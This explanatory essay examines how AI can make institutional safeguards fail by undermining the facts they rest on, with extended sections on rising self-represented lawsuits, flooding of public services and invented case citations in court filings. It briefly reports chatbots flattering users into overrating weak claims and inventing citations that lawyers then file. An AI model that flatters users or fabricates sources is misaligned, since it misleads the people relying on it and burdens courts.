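# When AI changes an institution so much that its safeguards stop working

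## Safeguards and the assumptions they rest on

Courts, stock exchanges, newspapers and government agencies have many safeguards, which are rules, procedures and practical obstacles that each keep a particular harm within limits. For example, a lawyer signs every brief that goes to a judge, and an exchange halts trading when prices fall too far. Most safeguards work only while certain facts about people stay true, such as that a lawsuit takes effort to write or that whoever signs a document has read it. Artificial intelligence (AI) can make such a fact false, as simpler automation did before it. People may then keep following the rule exactly while the harm grows.

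### The definition

A safeguard can take the form of an if-then statement. Let R be the rule, H the harm, and A₁ to Aₙ the facts that R depends on:

If A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ are all true, then following R keeps H within limits.

An assumption has failed when people follow a safeguard's rule but harm is no longer within limits because at least one of the assumptions behind the rule has become false.

A false assumption does not by itself prove that a safeguard has stopped working. The if-then statement covers only the case where the A's are true, and when one of them is false, another obstacle may still limit the harm. An increase in harm isn't enough proof either, because people may simply be breaking the rule. The word "become" also requires that the safeguard once worked. An assumption here is a fact about who acts, how much money or effort it takes, how fast they act, or what their motive is.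 It need not be written down, and often nobody has noticed it.

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) gives an example unrelated to computers. At common law, cattle owners had to pay for damage their animals did on other people's land. To protect drovers who used the open range, some American state legislatures passed "fencing-out" statutes, which let farmers recover for cattle damage only if they had put up a lawful fence. Here R is "no fence, no compensation", H is the loss of the open range, and the assumption is that fencing a large tract costs more than most farmers will pay. Barbed wire then made fencing cheap. Farmers could put up the fences that the statutes required for compensation, and the range closed without anyone breaking or amending the law.

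The farmers were delighted. In the definition, "harm" means whatever the safeguard was meant to limit, and the failure of an assumption does not establish whether that was worth limiting.

Legislators cannot avoid relying on assumptions, because any rule precise enough to use depends on facts that can change. Bennett Moses illustrates this with car brakes. A law that requires anti-lock brakes goes wrong as soon as someone builds a better brake. A law that sets a maximum stopping distance on a wet road would still work with the better brake, but it would make no sense for a car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A much more general rule, such as "All must act so as to preserve human life", depends on almost no assumptions but gives a car maker almost no guidance.

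### Five kinds of assumption

Five kinds come up again and again in courts, finance and journalism.

- Effort: a court can open its doors to every complaint because writing one takes work, an assumption that the recent rise in lawsuits by people without lawyers has put in doubt.
- A person who answers for a statement: a lawyer's signature on a brief protects the judge because a human being has checked the brief and can face punishment if it is false.
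- Time to step in: exchange staff can stop a runaway market only if it runs for longer than they take to notice, which was the trouble in the "flash crash" of 2010.
- Intent: a ban on agreeing prices with a rival limits overcharging only if rivals' prices seldom settle at a high level without an agreement.
- A publisher's dependence on its readers: a newspaper that prints falsehoods pays for them if it lives on readers who notice and leave.

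The assumption about intent has failed before. Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, traces the traditional rules of crime, accident and contract to small communities "where horses, not machines, did the heavy work". Those rules assumed that identifiable people did wrong on purpose, or at least carelessly. Industry then adulterated food and polluted rivers on such a scale that proving anyone's state of mind was slow and expensive. From the middle of the nineteenth century, English and American courts therefore stopped requiring proof of intent or negligence for such "public welfare" offences. Brownsword thinks the change mostly amounted to a tax on business.

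### Telling it apart from ordinary failure

Harm usually gets past a rule for a more ordinary reason than a failed assumption, such as someone breaking the rule. Brownsword recounts how an unauthorised drone near London Gatwick shut the airport for two days shortly before Christmas 2018. The airport would have stayed open if the operator had kept away.

Safeguards can also fail more subtly, through evasion. In 1974 the US Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, a law on workplace pensions and benefits. A little-noticed clause exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer financed them directly. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Jacob Hacker (2004) describes how companies then rushed to set up such plans, partly to escape the states' rules.

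In other cases, no rule covers the new practice. In vitro fertilisation broke no British law when it led to the birth of Louise Brown in 1978, but no law expressly authorised it until Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. A sound rule can also fail because the agency enforcing it has too few staff. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) mentions inspectorates whose staff numbers fail to keep up with population growth.

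Finally, some rules never worked. Regulators at first supposed that requiring consent would protect people's personal data online. Brownsword writes that it then became clear that users were signalling consent mechanically, without making a free and informed choice. Users seem never to have made such a choice on the internet, so this example fits better here, though one could also call it a failed assumption carried over from paper contracts.

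| What went wrong | Test question (a "yes" points to this row) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failed assumption | Do people follow a rule that used to limit the harm, although a fact it depended on has become false? | Fencing-out statutes after barbed wire |
| Disobedience | Would the harm have stayed within limits if everyone had followed the rule? | The Gatwick drone |
| Evasion | Did people rearrange their affairs in order to fall outside the rule? | Employers' self-financed health plans |
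| No rule | Did the conduct lie outside every specific rule from the start? | In vitro fertilisation before 1990 |
| Shortage of staff | Would more people doing the same checks bring the harm back down for good? | Too few inspectors |
| A rule that never worked | Was the harm already beyond the limit when the rule was new? | Click-through consent |

Real cases don't always fit the table's categories, and evasion is one example. Bennett Moses points out that a lawyer who finds a tax loophole is deliberately trying to escape the tax rule, whereas the people who built railways or the internet had other aims and affected the law only incidentally. This distinction is less helpful when someone deliberately uses an innocent tool to get round a rule. For example, a person could use a writing program meant for office letters to bury an opponent in lawsuits. The sensible question is whether the fact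 the safeguard relies on would have become false even if nobody had wanted to evade the rule. The answer affects the remedy, because a determined evader will look for a way round the next rule too.

Staffing is harder. If writing a complaint comes to take almost no effort, a court will have too few clerks, and hiring more will help only for a while. The shortage has a deeper cause, which is that the effort of writing used to limit the number of complaints and no longer does. An ordinary budget increase can solve the much easier problem of an inspectorate whose work grows in line with the population.

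People probably overestimate how much conduct no rule covers. *Regulatory connection I* (Brownsword and Goodwin, 2012) cautions against overstating the "regulatory void" around a new technology, since general doctrines such as product liability and informed consent will often give some protection. However, general doctrines also rest on assumptions.

### Policy drift

Political scientists use the term "policy drift", which Hacker defined as change in the operation or effect of a policy without significant change in its structure. He developed the idea to explain why American families were carrying more and more risk themselves even though most of the big social programmes had survived formal attack.

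Hacker argues that drift depends on how hard it is for the people who run a policy to turn it to new ends from the inside, and how hard it is for politicians to change it formally. Where both are easy, politicians rewrite the policy, as they did with welfare in 1996. Where only internal change is easy, the policy undergoes "conversion", as when employers reshape the benefits that the tax code subsidises while the tax code stays the same. Where internal change is hard but new legislation is possible, reformers add a new scheme on top of the old one, which is called "layering". Drift is most likely where both kinds of change are hard, so the policy stays the same while circumstances change. If this is right, the safeguards to worry about are firmly worded, well-defended ones in a gridlocked political system, which also look the safest on paper.

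A failed assumption is one way for drift to begin, but drift is the wider idea in most respects. Galvin and Hacker count the missing inspectors as drift, and also a minimum wage that loses value to inflation, even though stable prices are not a fact about who acts, how fast or with what motive. Hacker calls the self-financed health plans a textbook case of drift, although on the test above they are evasion. Drift also doesn't have to let any harm through, since two of the four policies that Galvin and Hacker study, welfare and disability insurance, drifted towards expansion. Drift is narrower in one respect, because it needs a policy or an institution that somebody could have updated, which rules out obstacles that nobody designed.

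Hacker adds that people who benefit from the gap between a policy and its surroundings need only block repairs, which is far easier and much less visible than passing a law. Galvin and Hacker note that drift can also happen without blocking, since legislators may be busy with other things. But even when an assumption fails by accident, the failure may well persist because someone benefits from it.

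### Regulatory disconnection

Roger Brownsword, a law professor at King's College London, and Goodwin set regulators four challenges in *Law and the Technologies of the Twenty-First Century*: prudence, legitimacy, effectiveness and connection. Connection means that regulation fits the technology it governs and continues to fit as the technology develops; disconnection is the loss of that fit. In the chapter *Regulatory connection II* (2012), they write that regulation would ideally "bind to the technology" and evolve with it. They discuss a parliamentary committee's proposal that Britain's food regulator review the suitability of its legislation on novel technologies every three years, and ask whether there is a better way. In a later paper for the body that oversees legal regulators, *The Regulation of New Technologies in Professional Service Sectors* (2019), Brownsword uses "sustainability"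 to mean that rules stay fit for purpose for a reasonable time despite new technology.

Disconnection is close to the idea of a failed assumption, but it is a relation between a regulation and a technology. The typical case is a statute about, say, embryos or personal data that no longer fits the science. Many of the safeguards that AI affects are not about technology. For example, a rule that lawyers must sign their briefs can fit the new circumstances and be entirely clear about what it requires, yet stop doing any good. In the four-part scheme, that looks at least as much like a problem of effectiveness as one of connection.

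Other writers also use the term "regulatory disconnection" for cases where people evade regulation on purpose. *Technology's Ability to Escape the Legal System* groups it with "regulatory escape" and gives examples of deliberate, even overt, evasion. Those cases are not failures of a safeguard's assumptions.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the best known of these ideas and the least precise. It is the claim that technology changes faster than law can respond, and people often associate it with the American law professor Gary Marchant. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) describes the gap as widening. Brownsword and Goodwin quote the internet activist John Perry Barlow, who wrote that law adapts at a pace "second only to geology in its stateliness".

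Many lawyers disagree. Joshua Fairfield writes in *Runaway Technology* that law "can keep up" and is often far ahead. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues that the existing general tools of the common law are the best available, while rules made for a specific new technology tend to entrench incumbents and then fail. Bennett Moses observes in a second essay, *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007), that old law usually covers new things without difficulty. Traffic rules, for example, apply to cars with electric windows. A Massachusetts court had little difficulty treating a name typed at the end of an email as a signature, because earlier courts had accepted one at the end of a telegram.

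These objections seriously weaken the pacing problem as a general claim. They do less damage to the idea of a failed assumption, which concerns one rule and one fact it relies on and doesn't depend on how fast law and technology change. Barbed wire would have undone the fencing-out statutes even if nobody had ever improved on it, and a legislature that could act overnight would still have had to notice the change. The appeal to the common law is also weaker here, because its tools rest on assumptions too. They generally need an injured person who sues and a defendant whose conduct a court can judge. The objectors are right about the burden of proof, though. Most old rules cope well with most new technology, so anyone who says a particular safeguard has stopped working needs to show which fact has changed and what harm followed.

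### Why technology unsettles law

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that follow technological change into four types. A new activity may need a special law. It may be unclear how existing law applies, as when courts in Tennessee had to decide whether a divorcing couple's frozen embryos were children or property. A rule may cover too much or too little. Or a rule may be obsolete because it rests on a premise that is no longer true.

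Obsolescence is the concept closest to a failed assumption, but it also covers rules that have merely become pointless. An 1872 California statute treated a husband who lived with his wife, and was not impotent, as the father of her child, and allowed no evidence to the contrary. Blood tests removed much of the reason for the rule, and the state changed it in 1980. The loss of its premise had made the rule needlessly crude, but had not released a harm that the rule once limited.

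Some failed assumptions are classified under other categories. In 1842 a Massachusetts court held that railway workers took on the risks of their job, partly on the theory that workers who bore the cost of accidents would do most to prevent them. Air brakes and automatic couplers later gave much of the power to prevent accidents to the companies, which had little incentive to pay for the equipment. Only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars in 1890 had train brakes. Congress required the equipment in 1893. Bennett Moses classifies this as a case of rules that cover too much or too little, although the change was in who could prevent the harm.

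Some safeguards also assume that something people already do will stay expensive or slow. These assumptions about effort and time can fail without any new kind of conduct appearing, which matters for AI. People could build fences before barbed wire, for example, but they couldn't afford enough of them. Bennett Moses concentrates instead on technology that makes new conduct possible, and remarks that making a widget "marginally faster or cheaper" rarely calls for a legal response. That may be true if the margin is small.

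### Safeguards that nobody designed

Some safeguards are deliberate, such as the circuit breaker an exchange installs to halt trading after a sharp fall. Others are accidental. Simon Chesterman's *Move Fast and Break Things* gives the standard example. Divorce proceedings were notionally public, but the file was a single paper copy in a government office, and an acquaintance or employer was very unlikely to go there and find it. Lawyers call this "practical obscurity". It disappeared once computers made the records searchable and the internet made the search available from anywhere, even though the files were no more public in law than before.

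Under the definition, the rule was that anyone could see a court file, the harm was the exposure of private lives, and the assumption was that looking at a file takes a trip and an afternoon. No legislature enacted that requirement. Accidental safeguards like this are easy to lose because they have no text for a committee to review and no official whose job is to maintain them, and because removing them looks like an improvement in service.

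Losing an obstacle to access is sometimes an improvement. In *Relativity* (2025), Bill Girdner, who writes for Courthouse News, argues that digital records "brought sunlight" into American courts and that practical obscurity is the ideology of a backlash against that openness. An obstacle that keeps out a prying employer will also slow down a reporter. Calling it a safeguard therefore assumes that the exposure it prevented would have done more harm than the scrutiny it prevented would have done good. Many people would accept that for divorce files, but it is much less obvious for a public official's court record.

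One possible repair is to put the obstacle back on purpose. Chesterman considers keeping data in separate places and building artificial delays into trading programs, and concedes that this may be the only way to keep using regulatory tools made for a human timescale. But he doubts it can last, and it sacrifices much of what made the systems valuable.

None of these changes required AI. Databases and search engines made court files easy to find, and the trading programs of 2010 and much of the pricing software that worries competition lawyers are also older automation. Chesterman attributes many of the changes in the digital economy to fast, efficient data processing rather than to real intelligence. These cases are evidence about AI only by analogy. The analogy is fairly good where an assumption failed because something became easy or fast. If an employer reads an employee's divorce file,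 the harm is much the same whatever kind of program found it. The analogy is much weaker where the outcome depended on how the software chose what to do. A program that adjusts prices by a fixed formula is a poor guide to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as trading or paying without a person approving each step. Chesterman expects autonomy and opacity to make the problems of speed more dangerous, which may be right, but the court records case is not evidence for it.

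## Safeguards that assume suing takes effort

Anyone in the United States can start a civil lawsuit without a lawyer by paying a fee and filing a complaint, a document explaining what the defendant did and why it was unlawful. Lawyers call people who do this self-represented, or "pro se", litigants. Courts have to deal with every complaint, however hopeless, but few people used to try writing one because it was so difficult. AI now removes much of that difficulty, which had been an accidental safeguard.

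### When a lawsuit is worth filing

Suppose that a person sues whenever the expected gain is larger than the cost of filing:

p × V > F + h × w

Here p is the chance of winning, V is the sum at stake, F is the court's fee, h is the hours of work and w is the value of an hour of the person's time.

A hypothetical plaintiff has a 5% chance of winning $20,000, which is worth $1,000 on average. Filing in federal court costs $405. If the paperwork takes 40 hours and an hour is worth $25, suing costs $1,405 in total, so the plaintiff doesn't file. If AI cuts the work to 5 hours, suing costs $530, so the plaintiff files. The court still spends as much on the case as before, because a judge has to read the complaint and rule on it. The plaintiff pays for none of that beyond the fee, so has no reason to take it into account.

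The model predicts more lawsuits, but it doesn't predict whether the average lawsuit will be weaker, because a lower cost of suing brings in both weak claims and strong claims for small sums. For a $20,000 claim, the lowest chance of winning that makes a lawsuit worthwhile has dropped from about 7% to 2.7%. A 60% chance of winning $2,000 is worth $1,200, which is less than it cost to sue before AI but more than it costs now.

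In practice, people seldom know p. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and if one persuaded the 5% plaintiff that the chance of winning was 15%, the claim would seem worth $3,000. That would justify suing even at the old cost.

The model also leaves out lawyers. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses a fuller version in which people can hire one. The people who use AI to sue then include both "entrants", who would not otherwise have sued, and "switchers", who would otherwise have paid a lawyer. Only entrants add to the number of cases.

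### Federal courts since ChatGPT

Shah and Levy, doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, leaving out prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. For almost two decades, about 11% of the cases had a self-represented party. The share then rose to 14.5% in fiscal 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. These cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides did not fall, so most of the additional self-represented litigants probably would not otherwise have sued. Many could still be people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer, if other new clients took their place at the law firms.

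The increase was concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where the main task is to set out the facts in a well-organised document. It was almost absent from patent and securities fraud cases, which need sustained expertise. Shah and Levy also divided 86 types of case into "simple" and "complex" groups by how often people represented themselves in each type before AI. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely moved in the complex one. We would expect this if AI saves drafting work, but anything else that encouraged the kind of people who already sued without lawyers would also have shown up mainly in the simple group.

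To measure the work these cases create, Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the items in a court's log of a case, such as motions, responses, orders and hearings. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Most of the increase came from there being more cases, but entries per case also rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries per case rose by 23% in cases run by lawyers. Even so, self-represented cases took no longer to finish than they had before the pandemic.

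Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026, through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged rose to 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample included complaints written by lawyers and probably overrepresented them, because lawyers and researchers supply most of the documents in the public archive it came from.

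Shah and Levy call their study "necessarily descriptive" and do not claim to have identified a causal effect. Everyone got access to the chatbots at the same time, so with no group without access, they can only compare the years before and after ChatGPT. Their conclusion nevertheless calls the rise "technology-driven", which goes further than their method allows.

### Other explanations for the rise

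Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* accepts that people use AI to write court papers, since "everyone is using AI to write everything", but disputes that AI is why they are in court. It offers several other explanations. Shah and Levy's figures are strong evidence against some of these but almost none against others.

One possible explanation for the rise in people suing without a lawyer is household debt, which reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025. The main mechanism Georgetown describes is that people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. That would increase the number of defendants without lawyers, but the number of federal cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked one rose from 19,705 to 39,167. Debt could still have produced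 some of these plaintiffs, such as homeowners suing to stop a foreclosure.

Georgetown Law also objects that filings started to rise in 2021, well before ChatGPT. One of the two data series that Shah and Levy use, which gives higher figures throughout, does show this: the self-represented share rose from 12.5% in fiscal 2021 to 14.1% in fiscal 2022. But it had also been 14.1% in 2019, so this looks like a recovery from the pandemic. By 2025 it was 19.9%.

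A better historical objection is that self-represented filings also rose during the Great Recession, before chatbots were available. Georgetown Law puts that increase at 42% between 2008 and 2012. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, in which Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts makes the same objection, puts it at nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, based on data from the federal courts' administrative office. Even the higher figure is smaller than the 52% increase between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, which took half as long and did not coincide with a comparable slump. Georgetown understates the recent rise by calling it 6%. The self-represented share grew from 11% to 17%, which is 6 percentage points but a relative increase of about half.

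The cuts in federal enforcement are harder to dismiss. Georgetown notes that by October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division lost 70% of its lawyers. People whom those agencies might once have helped may now be suing for themselves. The cuts can't explain why the self-represented share rose by three percentage points in fiscal 2024, which ended before the new administration took office. But about 10,000 of the 14,120 cases a year added between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025 were added in fiscal 2025. One would expect both AI and weaker enforcement to affect civil rights and consumer credit cases in particular, so the case types don't help to separate the two.

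Georgetown Law's doubts about the detector matter less. It says that detectors often mistake human writing for AI, especially writing by people whose first language isn't English, and that the benchmark for Pangram did not include legal text. Pangram's rate of one false alarm in 800 older complaints largely resolves the concern about legal text. It is less reassuring about non-native speakers, because the archive has too few self-represented plaintiffs. Georgetown also warns that detectors miss paraphrased AI text, but that would make the true share higher than 18%.

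Even a perfect detector of AI text could not show whether AI caused a lawsuit, because the plaintiff might have sued without it. Tashea told Law360 Pulse that nobody has been able to show whether AI is driving litigation that would not otherwise have come to court. That is correct, but the rise came soon after the chatbots, is almost entirely among plaintiffs, and took all but six states above their previous record. AI is probably responsible for a large part of the rise, but nobody knows how large.

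### Whether the new cases are weaker

Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases end. Among cases that finished within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%. Georgetown Law says the fall in losses may be a sign that self-represented people are doing better. But a dismissal is usually a defeat too, and dismissals and losses together fell only from 79% to 76%. The extra settlements are also ambiguous, since a defendant may pay to avoid the expense of fighting.

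*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion. Cohen-Sasson, who directs the Miami Law & AI Lab, has also posted the study as *Artificial Access to Justice*, with the same abstract and figures, so the two titles count as one piece of evidence. Its count of filings adds little to Shah and Levy's, because both studies use the Federal Judicial Center's database, but it adds a comparison between complaints that look AI-written and complaints that don't.

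Cohen-Sasson collected 12,842 complaints by people representing themselves in two categories where filings had grown quickly, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on how uniform its sentences were, how many words typical of AI it contained and how varied its vocabulary was. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so Cohen-Sasson counted only the increase above that earlier level. The increase amounted to 13.9% of the complaints written freely rather than on a court form.

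The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4 for the others. But judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of unflagged complaints, and 47.8% ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39%. Law360 Pulse also reports that plaintiffs won 6.4% of the AI-flagged cases and 8.4% of the others. That difference means very little, because only 47 flagged cases had ended in a clear judgment for either side, so 6.4% is three wins. Cohen-Sasson found no statistically significant difference in win rates.

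The two studies seem to disagree about quality, probably because they make different comparisons. Shah and Levy compare all self-represented cases before and after ChatGPT, while Cohen-Sasson compares two groups of recent complaints. A modest difference between those groups would hardly change the overall average. By Cohen-Sasson's count, self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so roughly a third of the later cases are extra. If the other two-thirds were dismissed at the old rate, a three-point rise in the overall dismissal rate means that the rate for the extra cases was about nine points higher, which is close to Cohen-Sasson's gap of 7.5 points. The calculation is rough because the studies cover different types of case and many recent cases are still pending. It suggests that the new cases are somewhat weaker than the old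 ones, but not that they are mostly junk.

It is also unclear how much AI itself harms a case. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots are better at legal-sounding prose than at the specific, plausible facts that federal judges look for. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases, or chatbots may flatter people into thinking a bad claim is a good one. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Its results may also reflect carelessness, since unedited chatbot drafts are easier to flag than rewritten ones.

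### Whether effort was ever a safeguard

In his interview with Law360 Pulse, Cohen-Sasson calls drafting a "friction filter" that used to screen out weaker lawsuits. Such a filter should remove more bad claims than good ones. In the model above, effort removes claims that are worth little relative to the hours they take, which can include good ones. It is also harder on people who write slowly or speak English as a second language, because their h is larger. It does little to stop an obsessive litigant with plenty of free time, whose w is close to zero.

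The effort of suing also kept out some legitimate claims. Before 2022, people without lawyers filed about 45 cases a year in the federal court in Vermont. In fiscal 2024 they filed 1,121. Shah and Levy traced nearly all of the increase to immigrants whose applications, for green cards among other things, had been stuck for a long time, some for two years or more. They were asking a judge to order the immigration agency to make a decision. One widely shared guide on Reddit described getting a free chatbot to write the request and then paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Shah and Levy consider these cases legitimate. The difficulty of suing had protected a slow government agency from them. The cases still all went to one small court, which the applicants chose partly because it was fast.

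Nan Zhong, a software manager who speaks English as a second language, told Law360 Pulse that none of the about 80 lawyers and legal organisations he approached would take a case over his son's rejection by several universities. He and his son then used AI to help them sue for racial discrimination, and have partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. A judge therefore thought part of that suit worth hearing, though this doesn't show that the claim is good. But in the same article, an Ohio defence lawyer describes a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently written with AI, until the court threw out the whole case. The lawyer thought the plaintiff would have recovered something with an attorney.

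The newcomers do not seem to be mainly poor. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The number with a waiver still rose by about 30% because there were so many more self-represented plaintiffs.

The effort of suing therefore limited the number of cases but did little to keep out bad ones. When less effort was needed, the number of self-represented cases nearly doubled, while their average quality changed only a little. The federal courts also only partly meet the definition of a failed assumption. Writing a complaint no longer takes much effort, but cases still finish as quickly as before, and Shah and Levy say that the courts are "not yet visibly buckling". The $405 fee and the demanding federal rules still limit the harm. State courts may be worse affected, because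 they hear over 90% of American cases, have simpler rules and typically charge about half the federal fee.

### Complaints to public bodies

Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, argues that modern states are full of processes that are hard to use, "often deliberately so", because this rations demand. In Britain, 39% more people brought claims against employers to employment tribunals in the year to March 2026, and tribunals are now listing hearings for 2029. This backlog is closer to a safeguard that has stopped working than anything in the American federal figures. Long delays hurt employees with good claims at least as much as their employers. However, the figures don't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

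The evidence on other British complaints is weaker. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reported in November 2026 that complaints to public bodies had grown greatly in number and length, and that many public servants blamed chatbots, but it gave no totals.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the broadest survey. It covered 2,288 services in 12 countries and found 84 where demand had surged and an official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI. These include the British online service for claiming money through the courts and Germany's social courts, some of which had 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and largely blame AI. In almost every example, a person had used a chatbot to write the text and then done the rest by hand. The survey is good evidence that officials in many places believe they have this problem. It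 can't show how often they are right, because it counted only surges that somebody had already attributed to AI, and some of those began before ChatGPT was released.

### Bans, caps and fees

In September 2026, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal warned that "busy courts can drown in a flood of filings that are difficult to navigate", as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad...*. The court directed its warning at a family lawyer, who denies using AI to write court papers. In October, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal described judges as "a limited human resource". *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that she was concerned about invented citations and about long, aggressive and incomprehensible submissions. She warned that judges will not always have time to explain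 why an AI-generated argument is baseless. That would also hurt self-represented people whose badly written documents contain a real point.

The Florida court went further on 18 November and ordered the clerk to reject all future filings from a disbarred lawyer unless a lawyer in good standing signs them, as Hill (2026) reports in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*. The man had filed more than 70 documents since April 2025, or roughly four a month, many of them allegedly written with AI. A determined person could file that many without AI, and courts dealt with such people long before it existed. A ban is a reasonable way to stop one of them, but it won't do much about the overall rise. Cohen-Sasson found that 79.4% of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the unflagged ones.

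Limits on each person have the same weakness elsewhere. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals publish them, roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026). October's total was still higher, at 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026). The cap may have slowed growth, because October is a day longer than September and submissions per day rose by only about 1%, whereas doubling in two years takes growth of about 3% a month. But a cap on individuals can't do much if most of the growth comes from people who each submit one or two papers.

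Schmitz and colleagues think that measures to reduce demand, such as fees, would probably stop most surges and are the fastest to introduce, but that they often make access less fair. For example, in the model, the court would have to raise its fee from $405 to $1,280 to bring the cost of suing back to $1,405. This would keep out the plaintiff with a 5% chance of winning $20,000, but also the one with a 60% chance of winning $2,000. It would also require cash, which some people don't have, in place of hours of work.

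A charge that only losers pay would better separate weak cases from strong ones. If the fee stayed at $405 and losers owed a further $600, the weak plaintiff would have a 95% chance of owing the $600, compared with 40% for the strong one.

| Rule | 5% chance of $20,000 | 60% chance of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI: suing costs $1,405 | Does not sue | Does not sue |
| With AI: suing costs $530 | Sues | Sues |
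| With AI and a $1,280 fee | Does not sue | Does not sue |
| With AI and a $600 charge for losing | Does not sue | Sues |

The charge would work less well in practice. A poor person with a strong claim might be afraid to risk $600, and someone convinced by a chatbot that they will win would not expect to pay it.

The alternative is to let courts handle more cases. Adding federal judges is slow, because only Congress can do it, and it last did so on a large scale in 1990. Shah and Levy suggest sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges, who are junior to the main federal judges, or relaxing the guidance that stops federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. Drafting with AI might let judges keep up with plaintiffs who do the same, but the parties would have to trust that the judge had checked the draft.

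## Safeguards that assume a person can answer for what a court is told

Judges rely mostly on lawyers to tell them what earlier courts decided and on witnesses to tell them what happened. The main protection against falsehood is that somebody has to answer for each statement. A lawyer who signs a brief without checking it risks a penalty, and a witness has to swear an oath and answer the other side's questions. AI can write a brief that nobody has checked and produce evidence that nobody in the courtroom can explain.

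### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party who doesn't have one, to sign every pleading and written motion. Whoever files the document certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. They also certify that they aren't filing it to harass someone or cause delay. A judge can punish a breach, but only as much as is needed to deter a repetition. If the other side asks for the punishment, the signer first gets 21 days to withdraw the document.

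The judge can see that a filing is signed but not whether the signer checked the law in it, so Rule 11 limits false statements of law only if signers usually do check.

Lawyers used to do much of the checking of a citation in the course of writing it. A citation gives the names of the parties, the year, and the volume and page where the decision appears, and lawyers ordinarily got those details by finding the case. They could still misread it, or copy the citation from someone else's brief without opening the case. But making up a case would have been fraud, and more trouble than finding a real one. A chatbot can write a perfectly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist, and a lawyer may paste it into a brief and sign as usual without knowing the case is fake.

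### Invented citations since 2023

The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several cases. That lawyer was not admitted in the federal court, so a colleague signed the brief without looking up the cases. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the judge, who asked for copies. The passenger's lawyers then sent in opinions that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty for what he called "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

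Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It leaves out most cases where the other side only alleged this. The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It held 1,398 in early May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, of which 1,492 were American.

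It is not clear whether the problem is still growing. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that Charlotin has found a decrease this year, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. But the database grew by about five cases a day both from December to May and from May to October, which looks more like a plateau. Among American lawyers, Vaquill counts a clear rise, from 4 decisions in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. Courts often rule months after a brief is filed, so a recent improvement may not have shown up yet.

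People without lawyers account for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. More people are now suing without a lawyer, which probably explains part of the 885. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the firms in 114 cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Half were lawyers practising alone, another 40% were firms with 25 lawyers or fewer, and two firms had more than 1,000. This partly reflects how common small firms are in America, but small firms are also less likely to have spare staff to check citations.

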